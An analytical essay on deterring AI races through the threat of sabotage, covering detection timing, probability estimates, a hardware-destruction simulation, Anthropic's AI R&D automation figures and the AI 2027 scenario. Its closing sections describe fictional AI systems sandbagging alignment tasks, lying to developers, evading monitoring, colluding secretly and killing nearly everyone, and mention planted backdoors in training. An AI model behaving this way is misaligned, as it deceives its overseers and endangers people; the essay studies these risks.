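Arnold worries that a laboratory might achieve a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before a rival clearly understood what was happening. He refers to the fast takeoff that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014, in which a system becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. That would leave too little time for spies to report or officials to deliberate.

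Sabotage takes more work when the targets are spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing leading models and several more in Europe, and some companies spread a single project over many sites. He thinks sabotage is easier for China for now, because Western laboratories have lax security and open societies are easier to spy on. American agencies can study the models that Chinese companies publish, but he expects them to find Chinese laboratories much harder to infiltrate.

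Spying could also raise tensions by itself. Agents who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods too, so each side could use what it learns to speed up its own project, and the target can't tell whether the spies have come to watch or to catch up. Arnold recalls that botched spy missions almost led to dangerous escalation during the Cold War. Because so much is at stake, he also expects strong incentives for extreme secrecy and counter-espionage, and perhaps for false information that makes a project look less advanced than it is. Such secrecy would make misaligned systems harder to catch, even if nobody ever attacked. (Attacks on nuclear programmes offer some evidence of how real sabotage affects secrecy.)

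### False alarms and missed alarms

Arnold describes the choice facing a frightened government that has some evidence of a coming breakthrough. It can wait for better information or attack at once, and it may be wrong either way:

| | The rival is close to superintelligence | The rival is not close |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack now** | The attack may stop the project, at the cost of retaliation | False alarm: a needless attack, followed by retaliation and escalation |
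| **Wait** | Missed alarm: the rival becomes dominant | No conflict, and time to learn more |

A little algebra shows how much certainty a government would need before attacking. Let q be its estimate of the chance that the rival is close, s the chance that an attack works, C the cost of retaliation and D the cost of being dominated. A government that simply weighs averages will attack if

q × s × D > C, which is the same as q > C ÷ (s × D)

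If domination is ten times as bad as retaliation and an attack is certain to work, a 10 per cent suspicion is enough for the government to attack. If the attack has only a 50 per cent chance of working, the suspicion must reach 20 per cent. In both cases the government would attack while thinking the rival was probably not close. If retaliation would be as bad as domination, it would never attack on suspicion alone.

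False alarms should therefore be most common with covert sabotage that takes few resources, which is also the kind least likely to start a war. Even so, some of these attacks would hit careful projects, which a threat against recursion is supposed to spare.

Arnold adds that each side knows the other is making this calculation. A government that expects an attack as soon as its own project looks close may attack first. He calls this a preemptive spiral, and it can happen even if neither side has started a recursion.

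### The reply: slow enough to see, and vague enough to deter

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about speed by saying that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. Hendrycks had earlier written on X, in a post that MIRI quotes, that a recursion would "be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". If it proved too fast to disrupt, Hendrycks and Khoja would use the same inspections to enforce earlier red lines with wider safety margins. They thereby concede to Abecassis that recursion may not be the right place for the line.

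They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. Laws use deliberately loose words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave, and they consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, unusually fragile. But they agree that a threat to attack anyone who builds "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with no settled meaning) would be too vague to guide a rival. States would start with a loose line and clarify it through continuing talks.

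The legal comparison is only partly convincing. Courts decide what was reasonable after the fact, with evidence from both sides, and a government considering sabotage has no court to consult. A vague line may still restrain the developer, which might stay well back if it can't tell where the line is. But vagueness doesn't help the government, which has to decide whether its rival has crossed the line and may have only fragments of evidence.

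The two sides also mean different things by speed. Hendrycks and Khoja mean how long a recursion would last, while Arnold means how much of that time would pass before anyone outside knew about it. A recursion could last a year and still surprise a rival that spent ten months debating its intelligence reports.

### AI research at Anthropic in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI can do large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August.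 It worked at AL3 or above on more than 90 per cent of the work that Anthropic measured, and at AL5 on none of it.

By the proposal's definition, then, Anthropic had not started a recursion. But it did have about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Hendrycks's example of a red line was thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. Anthropic had that many agents, but its case differed in who set the tasks and checked the results. A spy could count agents much more easily than judge how closely people supervised them.

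The index is rough. Anthropic built it from internal messages and documents, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warnings that laboratories have no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. They want to track other measures as well, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, and to ask whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Anthropic's figures offer limited evidence on that question. In one week of July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power for the company's AI research, but about 12 per cent of the computing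 power for the research that AI systems drove. The company considers these estimates conservative, and they cover only that week at one laboratory.

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of it to the use of AI. Staff told METR that research still advanced mainly with AI as an assistant.

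These findings support Arnold's argument about hardware. A government that tracked only Anthropic's chips and data centres would have missed what METR considers the main cause of the speed-up. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the acceleration also shows up only when analysts include models that Anthropic had not released. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is an older name for much the same idea as recursion.) The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the three most recent of these models finished training between July and October.

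METR cautioned that its main index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more dramatic. But more automation could make the estimate too low. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but said it had little confidence in that conclusion. Readers can't check much of this because METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

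If automation doubles the pace of AI research, developers have half as long to study each generation of models, even if people still direct the work. A red line at full autonomy does not prevent this. The threat of sabotage might still slow the last step to full autonomy, but a developer could lose much of its time for safety work before then.

### When a foreign service could have known

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's own line for automated AI research as the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed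 Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The estimates then rose. In its system card (a document published with a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated the speed-up in September at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi, and in its card for Haiku 5.5 it estimated 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 on the same kind of test included newer unreleased models. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi also quotes, took her colleagues' findings as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

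Anthropic then issued two documents that could easily confuse an outsider. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that it believed the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, the company announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had itself met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the first assessment concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's expected progress.

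People could disagree about whether Anthropic has reached a doubling even if they accept the same figures, because the answer depends on whether they count only AI's contribution. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just short of a doubling. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough for either side to be right.

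The answer to when a foreign service could have said that Anthropic had crossed the line depends on which line it was watching:

| Possible red line | When Anthropic reached it | What an outsider would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of AI agents working on AI research | By August 2026 | The company's announcement in September, or earlier access to its internal systems |
| AI leading a quarter of the research | August 2026 | The same announcement, or enough internal records to rate the work |
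| Progress at twice the earlier pace | About October 2026, on METR's uncertain estimate | Test scores of unreleased models |
| Fully autonomous research | Not by October 2026 | Knowledge of how far people still directed the work |

A service that applied the proposal's definition strictly could not have truthfully announced a crossing at any point up to October. One that cared about speed might have suspected a crossing in the summer, but only if it had access to secret test scores, and it would have been contradicting Anthropic's published assessment. It could have pointed to the 10 November filing using public statements alone, but the company was forecasting in that filing rather than reporting.

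Espionage might have helped, but it could also have misled. In informal Slack polls, the company's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because staff had given them little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. A spy who read the same messages might have reported a twelvefold speed-up, more than the tenfold one that Hendrycks and colleagues use to illustrate a recursion.

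These events support the reply about speed more than the reply about visibility. The faster trend began around October 2025 and people were still in charge a year later, so the approach has taken many months. But METR needed 11 weeks with privileged access to produce an estimate, which ranged from 1.3 to 3. If a recursion took three months, an inquiry that long would last for nearly all of it. If progress were ten times faster, about two years of ordinary progress would happen in those 11 weeks.

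Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He was concerned about competitors, but governments would face the same dilemma, because the details a rival needs to judge whether a developer has crossed the line could also help the rival cross it.

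A threat of sabotage would give developers another reason to stay silent. Anthropic volunteered its index, invited METR in and announced that it had met its threshold, but a company that expected an attack in response would hesitate to do any of these things. Developers clearly below the line that would trigger sabotage might still want to publish evidence of human supervision to reassure rivals. Those close to it would have the strongest reason for secrecy, and they are also the ones that outside researchers most need to examine for misalignment.

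Anthropic's own plans would also make a late attack harder. Rodriguez says that by the time the company reaches its threshold, it intends to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. These are sensible protections against theft, and the monitoring might catch a misaligned system. But a foreign intelligence service that waited for the pace to double would find the project better guarded and harder to see into around the time it had to decide whether to act.

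## Two estimates of the delay that sabotage would buy

Once a government has decided its rival has crossed a red line, the value of sabotage depends on how long it delays the rival. Oscar Delaney estimated the chance that Chinese threats and attacks would slow American AI by at least six months. An analyst he mentored then simulated how many years a country would lose if attackers destroyed its computing hardware. Neither could draw on a real campaign against a rival's AI industry, so both estimates rest on judgement and forecasts of how AI will develop.

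### Three steps to a slowdown

Delaney's figure of about 25 per cent combines the probabilities of three steps: China fears losing nearly all its power (70 per cent), delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent) and sees the United States back down (60 per cent). He collected the best arguments for and against each step, without endorsing all of them.

In the first step, China's losing nearly all its power means that the Communist Party falls or the country stops being a great power. Beijing would probably see the danger coming, since American projects are unlikely to be secure enough to hide their progress. However, it is uncertain whether a superintelligence could defeat China's nuclear weapons, and Delaney points out that tracking a technology is easier than predicting its effects. Chinese leaders could receive accurate reports from their spies on American laboratories and still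 fail to see how the results would change the balance of power.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives more reason for doubt. A state that built human-level AI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might prove unworkable. The report adds that building such AI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that this goal does not guide Chinese developers as it does those in Silicon Valley.

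An adversary can also be unsure about American intentions. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list three things a rival government might doubt: that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival. If Beijing were 90 per cent sure of each, it would see a 73 per cent chance of such a threat. If American reassurance lowered only Beijing's confidence in the third, to 50 per cent, the chance would fall to about 41 per cent. By the false-alarm calculation in the previous section, a government that thought retaliation half as bad as domination, and was certain that an attack would work, would attack at 73 per cent but not at 41 per cent.

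Reassuring a rival is hard, however, because an aggressive government would make the same promises as a restrained one and would gain even more from avoiding an attack while it finished building its AI. Patell and Guest add that a government's aims may change once it has overwhelming power, so even a sincere promise may not last. They expect no single measure to be enough, though several together might reassure a rival that was uncertain to begin with.

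China's distrust is also the best reason to expect the second step, an attack. The United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests. But Delaney notes that even a dominant America might not find it worthwhile to crush China, because the effort would divert resources from very rapid economic growth and any surviving Chinese warheads would put American cities at risk.

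Fear of escalation is the best reason to expect China to hold back. AI infrastructure is closely tied to American economic and military power, so Washington might see an attack as more aggressive than Beijing intended. China's long-range missiles add to this risk, because the United States apparently could not tell whether an incoming missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead. China might also hope to keep up by stealing American models, as Wildeford and Delaney suggest, but a country with far fewer chips may fall behind even with the same models. However, the taboo on striking civilian data centres may be weakening. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though neither country has nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

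The third step depends partly on whether Washington believes the threat. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American leaders might mistake a real one for a bluff. They might also expect developers to carry on despite the damage. Delaney replies that China could plant hidden flaws in a system during training, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then distrust the system too much to use it for military work.

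A system with a saboteur's hidden instruction would be misaligned, because it would pursue a goal its developers did not intend. They might struggle to tell it from a system that became misaligned by accident. Searching for planted flaws could also reveal accidental ones, so some of that effort would count as safety work.

### How far the 25 per cent can move

The table shows the result when one step changes to 50 or 80 per cent and the others keep Delaney's values.

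| Step that changes | Result if the step is 50% | Result if the step is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power | 18% | 29% |
| China attacks and causes a delay of six months or more | 21% | 34% |
| The United States backs down | 21% | 34% |
| All three | 13% | 51% |

Even if one of the steps were certain, the overall probability would still be below one half. Anyone who thinks such a slowdown is more likely than not must therefore be more confident than Delaney about at least two steps.

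The 25 per cent also differs from the chance of a six-month delay, which is 42 per cent on Delaney's figures. The second step is true only if attacks have already caused such a delay, and the third step is whether the United States then stops or carries on despite the damage.

The definition also excludes some successful threats. If fear of attack kept the United States from racing at all, China would have nothing to attack, and the second step would be false even though the threat had worked. Delaney writes that if the United States thought it very likely that China would attack and that the United States would give in, its best strategy might be "to not (visibly) race in the first place". A government could follow this strategy while racing in secret, since it rules out only visible racing.

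He treats the three steps as largely independent. Their probabilities can be multiplied even if they are not, provided that each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened. But the figures are hard to choose, because the same facts affect several steps at once. As he notes, China will be less willing to attack if it expects a fierce American response. Suppose that 60 per cent of possible American governments would back down, that China could tell which ones, and that every attack succeeded. China would attack only those governments, so America would back down after every attack, and the result would be 42 per cent instead of 25.

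Other connections lower the result. The belief that superintelligence brings dominance frightens China, but it may also persuade the US government that superintelligence is worth a war. If that reduced the chance of the US backing down to 30 per cent, the result would be about 13 per cent.

### Which leaders would use force

Delaney expects a frightened China to act. Researchers at RAND are more doubtful about military attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when a state would go to war over artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables on which their answer depends:

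1. the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
2. how well the available ways of preventing it would work;
3. what those methods would cost;
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including severe coercion once the rival is stronger.

The first variable corresponds roughly to the first step in Delaney's chain, and the next two relate to the second step. The last doesn't correspond to any step, but it could matter a great deal. A state that expects to fight its rival anyway loses less by fighting now, so a data centre that would be safe in a calm decade might become a target during a crisis over Taiwan.

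According to the passages Clark quotes, leaders are most likely to attack if they believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. They would also have to believe they could prevent the shift by force without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to attack. Clark warns that when advisers explain to leaders how powerful AI may become, they could help them prepare for it but could also make them more willing to attack.

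Leaders would rarely hold all these beliefs at once. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyzes three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest place this work at the low extreme of the debate about how likely preventive conflict is, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme.

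The disagreement with Delaney is smaller than it looks. His 60 per cent applies only if China expects to lose nearly all its power, and he counts hacking and covert sabotage as attacks, as well as war. If the RAND finding is right, most of his 42 per cent chance of a successful attack must come from hacking and covert sabotage.

David Abecassis objects that developers can go back to an earlier copy of a system. His objection applies most strongly to quiet methods, where developers lose only the work done since that copy. If they notice tampering within two weeks, each successful attack sets them back about two weeks, and a saboteur would need 13 successes to cause a six-month delay. If they take three months to notice, two successes are enough. The delay depends mostly on how quickly developers detect interference, and they would presumably get better at this with practice.

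### What destroying hardware would achieve

The simulation models what an attack on computing hardware would achieve, but not whether anyone would dare to attack. Khoja, who defends mutual assured AI malfunction, and Abecassis, who criticises it, both commented on the work.

The analyst starts with a target, the effective computing power that a developer needs to train a system of a given ability, such as a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. Effective computing power combines the number and speed of the chips with the efficiency of the algorithms, so halving the computation needed to train a system has the same effect as doubling the chips. The simulation takes its account of software progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and its forecast of worldwide hardware growth from Romeo Dean. More hardware also speeds up algorithm research by letting researchers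 run more experiments. The analyst put China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 14 per cent and reduced it to 9 per cent by the time of the attack, assuming that tighter controls would partly cut off imports, smuggling and remote access.

The simulation then removes hardware and measures how much later each country reaches the target:

| What the attackers destroy | Effect on the timetable |
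|---|---|
| Between 50 and 90 per cent of existing computing power, once | Very little delay |
| Leading chip factories | At best, nearly ten times as much delay, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Existing computing power and the factories together | Not much more delay at best, but late attacks lose less of their effect |
| Existing computing power and the factories, then 90 per cent of new hardware every month | The longest delay |

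The analyst summarises the results as a delay of roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years.

An invented example helps explain why losing 90 per cent of the hardware matters so little. A country has 100 units of computing power, and its stock doubles every year. Attackers destroy 90 units, but the factories keep delivering on schedule. The country is left with 10 units, as much as it had more than three years earlier. After one year it has 110 units instead of 200, which puts it about ten months behind. After two years it has 310 instead of 400 and is about four months behind. If the attackers had instead stopped the factories for two years and left the chips alone, the country would have stayed at 100 units and fallen two years behind, although a developer that needed only 100 units to finish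 would not have been delayed.

Attacks on chip factories work best early, when governments have the least evidence that a dangerous system is coming. By the time the evidence is strong, the developer has already installed most of the chips it needs. A state that waits until AI research is automated is likely to attack after that point.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* roughly equates ten times as much computing power with a lead of one to two years. A lasting loss of 90 per cent of a project's computing power should therefore delay it by about one to two years, which is at the lower end of the simulated range. This rule of thumb is for two countries that keep learning from each other's advances, so it may understate the delay for a leader with nobody to copy.

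### What would shorten or lengthen the delay

A government under attack could give its leading developer most of the hardware that survived. The simulation assumes that the government hands over 90 per cent of it and a similar share of later deliveries, and that the developer stops serving customers and uses everything for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on computing power and factories. After an attack on the factories alone, the leading developer can even end up with more computing power than it would have had in peace. Suppose a developer owns 20 of a country's 100 units of computing power and attackers destroy half the total. If the government gives it 90 per cent of the rest, it has 45. The analyst suggests that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, meant to slow American AI, might backfire in this way by frightening Washington into pooling its chips.

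Other omissions would make the real delay longer. The simulation assumes that the defender pays whatever is necessary to keep to its building plans, but investors and insurers would probably hesitate to put billions of dollars into a likely target. It counts only the loss of computing hardware, not of power supplies or staff, and it doesn't estimate the effects of cyberattacks or economic sanctions. It also assumes that AI speeds up its own development. If algorithms improve more slowly than the AI Futures Project expects, making up for destroyed chips will take longer.

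The attack would also be very difficult to carry out. The analyst conservatively counts several dozen targets, some of which might have several buildings that would each need a separate strike, while Mazarr speaks of hundreds. China would need to hit many more sites than the United States would, with armed forces less able to fight far from home. China also depends on imported chips, so an attack on American supplies would damage its own industry. An American counterattack could then leave it further behind.

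The simulation is therefore evidence against a stalemate that relies on destroying hardware, because a state willing to absorb the damage and keep building would eventually reach its target. This result is less of a problem for the modest version of the proposal, since Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that the threat would win some years to negotiate. The simulation also does not measure deterrence, so it leaves open whether a government would give up a project to avoid a three-year setback or accept the setback for the sake of dominance.

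### The expected delay, and whose delay it is

Delaney's probabilities say nothing about length beyond the six-month minimum, and the simulation says nothing about probability. Together they give a rough average:

expected delay = 0.25 × (delay if the United States backs down) + 0.17 × (delay if it is attacked and carries on)

The remaining 58 per cent adds nothing to the average, because in those cases China never causes a six-month delay. If both delays are only six months, the average is about two and a half months. If an American climbdown leads to a two-year slowdown and an attack without a climbdown causes a one-year delay, the average is eight months. Making the slowdown two years longer would add six months to the average, and making the delay from an attack without a climbdown two years longer would add four, so diplomacy after the attack matters at least as much as the size of the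 attack. Using the simulation here also pushes the estimate up, because it describes large strikes on hardware and Delaney thinks more severe attacks are much less likely.

These figures are for the American project, but the risk to the world depends on whoever finishes first. Suppose that, without interference, the United States would need two more years to build superintelligence and China three. If Chinese attacks delay the Americans by three years, they finish in year five, so China builds the first system in year three and the world gains one year. If the United States attacks China instead, the world gains no time, because the Americans still finish in year two.

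Burdette and Demelash also judge preventive attack more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent one, which makes this more worrying. The attacker would then already have AGI, and its target would be a project that was not going to finish first anyway. CNAS recommends that the American government rehearse when and how it might act against a Chinese AGI project, so some strategists in Washington are at least considering such attacks. An attack could still reduce misalignment risk if the leader used its longer lead to work more carefully. However, the threat would not oblige it to, and Patell and Guest warn that frightened rivals may become more reckless to keep pace.

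The drawback of an attack by the state in second place is that it removes the leader's margin, and two level projects have less time to spare for safety than one that is comfortably ahead. The world gains the most when both countries slow down, which could happen through an agreement or an attack on chip factories that supply both.

### What the time is worth

A delay caused by destroying hardware helps alignment research less than an agreed delay, because safety researchers lose hardware too. Suppose a developer gives 6 per cent of its computing power to safety work, about the share that Anthropic reported for one week of July 2026. If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of its hardware, the developer would have to raise that share to 60 per cent to run the same experiments. It would instead be under pressure to cut the share and use the surviving hardware to catch up. Some safety work needs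 little computing power, so the loss would be smaller than these figures imply.

The analyst doubts that anyone would use the delay well. A state that had just lost its data centres would have good reason to treat its rival as an imminent threat. It would probably spread its projects among hardened facilities, put them under military or intelligence control, and look first for AI capabilities that could defeat the attacker. If the attacker used its advantage to impose inspections, the other side would be under intense pressure to evade them. Such secrecy, hardening and haste raise the chance of misalignment.

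On Delaney's probabilities, these effects could offset each other. Assume that somebody eventually builds a dangerous system, and that without any threat it has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned. Suppose, with invented figures, that a negotiated slowdown lowers this to 15 per cent, while an attack followed by a hidden and hurried project raises it to 25. Weighted by his probabilities, the average is 19.6 per cent, barely below the 20 per cent without a threat. On his odds, the threat delays AI but makes misalignment more likely, unless a negotiated slowdown reduces the risk by at least two-thirds as much as a project that continues under attack raises it.

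## AI 2027, a scenario of sabotage against a hardened project

These averages leave out the order in which events might happen. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one possible story almost month by month. In the story, American hackers attack a well-protected Chinese AI project, and an American company finds signs that its own best system is misaligned and has to decide whether it can risk slowing down.

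The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts of software progress went into the hardware simulation, published AI 2027 in April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, who tops a RAND forecasting leaderboard, and Thomas Larsen, who used to do research at MIRI. They started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and threw away whole drafts until they had one they found plausible.

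A scenario this detailed is bound to be wrong in places. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that he and his co-authors wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that a specific case can be worth working through even if it is unlikely. Kokotajlo and colleagues used roughly the single most likely dates in their view, though their median date for human-level AI is somewhat later. Up to the end of 2026 they mostly extrapolate existing trends. After that they rely much more on guesswork, and they think progress during 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario.

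### Theft, retaliation and an isolated site

Two fictional companies lead the race, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind. The Chinese government starts merging the country's best researchers into a group led by DeepCent. It also starts building a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with secure housing and offices for the staff, and sends more than 80 per cent of its new chips there. This hardening starts more than six months before any American attack.

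In February 2027 Chinese spies and hackers steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained system. Agent-2 can triple the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. The American president retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent. By then 40 per cent of China's AI computing power is at the new site, which has no connections to outside networks and divides its work into separate compartments, so the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent hurries to get the stolen system running. The sabotage causes almost no delay. It may add some haste, although DeepCent would have hurried to use Agent-2 anyway.

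We can learn little about deterrence from this episode, because nobody in the story has announced a red line and the president is punishing a theft. It is more useful for judging whether hackers can stop a hardened project. In AI 2027, China isolates its site before the Americans have a reason to attack it, but an earlier attack might not have worked better. MIRI's David Abecassis points out that chips of different makes, run by different organisations, are hard to disable all at once, because the defenders can notice the attack and switch machines off before it spreads. China's chips were scattered in much this way before the merger.

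In response to the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and from May the government requires security clearances for work on its models. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and some AI safety sympathisers, who it fears might become whistleblowers. British government testers don't see the newest systems. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with them before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company.

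This secrecy raises the chance of misalignment by removing people who might notice or report it. But espionage causes the secrecy, which would probably happen without any threat of sabotage. A government that feared attack as well as theft would have one more reason for secrecy, so critics can fairly blame MAIM only for the secrecy that the fear of attack adds.

By August, China is leaving the chips at its less protected sites out of the central project because it fears more American cyberattacks. This is a small example of a threat causing delay without an attack, since China gives up undamaged computing power.

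### A two-month lead

In August the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres as a last resort. China, which is two months behind and short of chips, tries to interest American diplomats in an arms control treaty, but fails because officials in Washington would rather increase their lead.

In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. With 300,000 copies at work, OpenBrain makes about a year's progress in algorithms every week, and its staff can barely follow what the copies are doing. Agent-3, an older system that OpenBrain uses as a monitor, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do them badly. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it often processes ideas about deception and AI takeover,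 sometimes during unrelated work.

None of this is proof, but the safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 until it knows more. The company's leaders are interested, but they fear that a pause would let China take the lead. In October somebody leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government responds by setting up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain.

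The less worried researchers tell the committee that slowing down would sacrifice the lead unless the government negotiated a last-minute treaty or sabotaged the Chinese project, which would probably take military strikes. Both options seem extreme. Hardening matters most at this point in the story. If hackers could still disrupt DeepCent, the committee might be able to slow OpenBrain down without losing its lead, but China has isolated the site, so sabotage would probably require military strikes.

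Milder sabotage would have helped only a little. In one of the two endings, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 25 per cent and later by 40 per cent. At those rates, a two-month lead would last about three to six weeks longer. That might be enough time to run a few more tests on Agent-4, but probably not to design and train a safer replacement.

The committee is under pressure to hurry because OpenBrain's leaders fear that China will succeed. They don't seem to expect China to attack them, so the pressure doesn't come from a sabotage threat.

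### The two endings

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, so the difference comes down to two members changing sides.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| The vote | Keep using Agent-4 | Slow down and reassess |
| American AI | Quick fixes remove the warning signs, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals | Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and train systems whose reasoning people can read |
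| American lead | Grows to three months | Disappears by December 2027, then slowly returns |
| Sabotage after the vote | Plays almost no part | Slows DeepCent by 25 per cent, then 40 per cent |
| Chinese AI | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Result | The two countries' AI systems make a secret deal, and their joint successor kills almost everyone in 2030 | The Chinese system betrays its government, and a small American committee controls the most powerful AI |

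Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the race ending, which they found most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. They don't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan, and they admit that it relies on optimistic assumptions about how hard alignment is to solve.

China's behaviour in the race ending is the clearest departure from MAIM. By November 2027 the Chinese leader understands that American AI could bring down his government, and researchers have also made him afraid of misalignment. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state in this position to sabotage its rival. Instead, he offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" In terms of Delaney's three steps, China expects to lose nearly all its power but doesn't cause a serious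 delay. The story gives no detailed reason why China holds back. If China had attacked, the race might have slowed or turned into a war, so the ending depends heavily on the assumption that it wouldn't attack, which supporters of MAIM would reject.

In the slowdown ending, China does consider going to war, and a note there refers readers to the MAIM proposal. The two governments also consider a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but they are too suspicious of each other to choose any of these.

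Both sides are hacking each other by then. The 25 per cent slowdown in China includes time lost to its own precautions, such as testing a set of training data many times in case the Americans have tampered with it. At that pace DeepCent needs 16 months to do a year's work. By February 2028 the Americans have more capable AI and can plan attacks on the isolated site through its chip suppliers, small staff and power supply, and a year's work takes DeepCent 20 months. Isolation protects the Chinese site well at first and less well after a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues give both slowdowns as estimates, and they cite a theoretical paper that they read as predicting that defence will eventually win.

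All four channels now affect DeepCent. The attacks delay it, the secrecy and hardening isolate it, and it can't slow down without falling further behind. Its leaders suspect that their system is misaligned, as Agent-4 was, and look for an alignment method that is quick and doesn't reduce performance. DeepCent has even less alignment expertise than OpenBrain had the previous August. It picks a method that everyone in the room thinks will probably work, but it fails.

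DeepCent's system is misaligned even in the race ending, where sabotage hardly matters, so the race and the shortage of expertise may be enough by themselves to make the Chinese system misaligned. Sabotage plausibly made things worse by using up time and effort that DeepCent needed, but AI 2027 has no version of the story without it.

In AI 2027, slowing China doesn't make the Americans more willing to wait. In April 2028 some of OpenBrain's researchers beg for more time to check that their new superintelligence is aligned. OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind, even though American attacks have cut DeepCent's pace by 40 per cent. The system turns out to be aligned, but the researchers know that if it weren't, they might not find out until it was too late.

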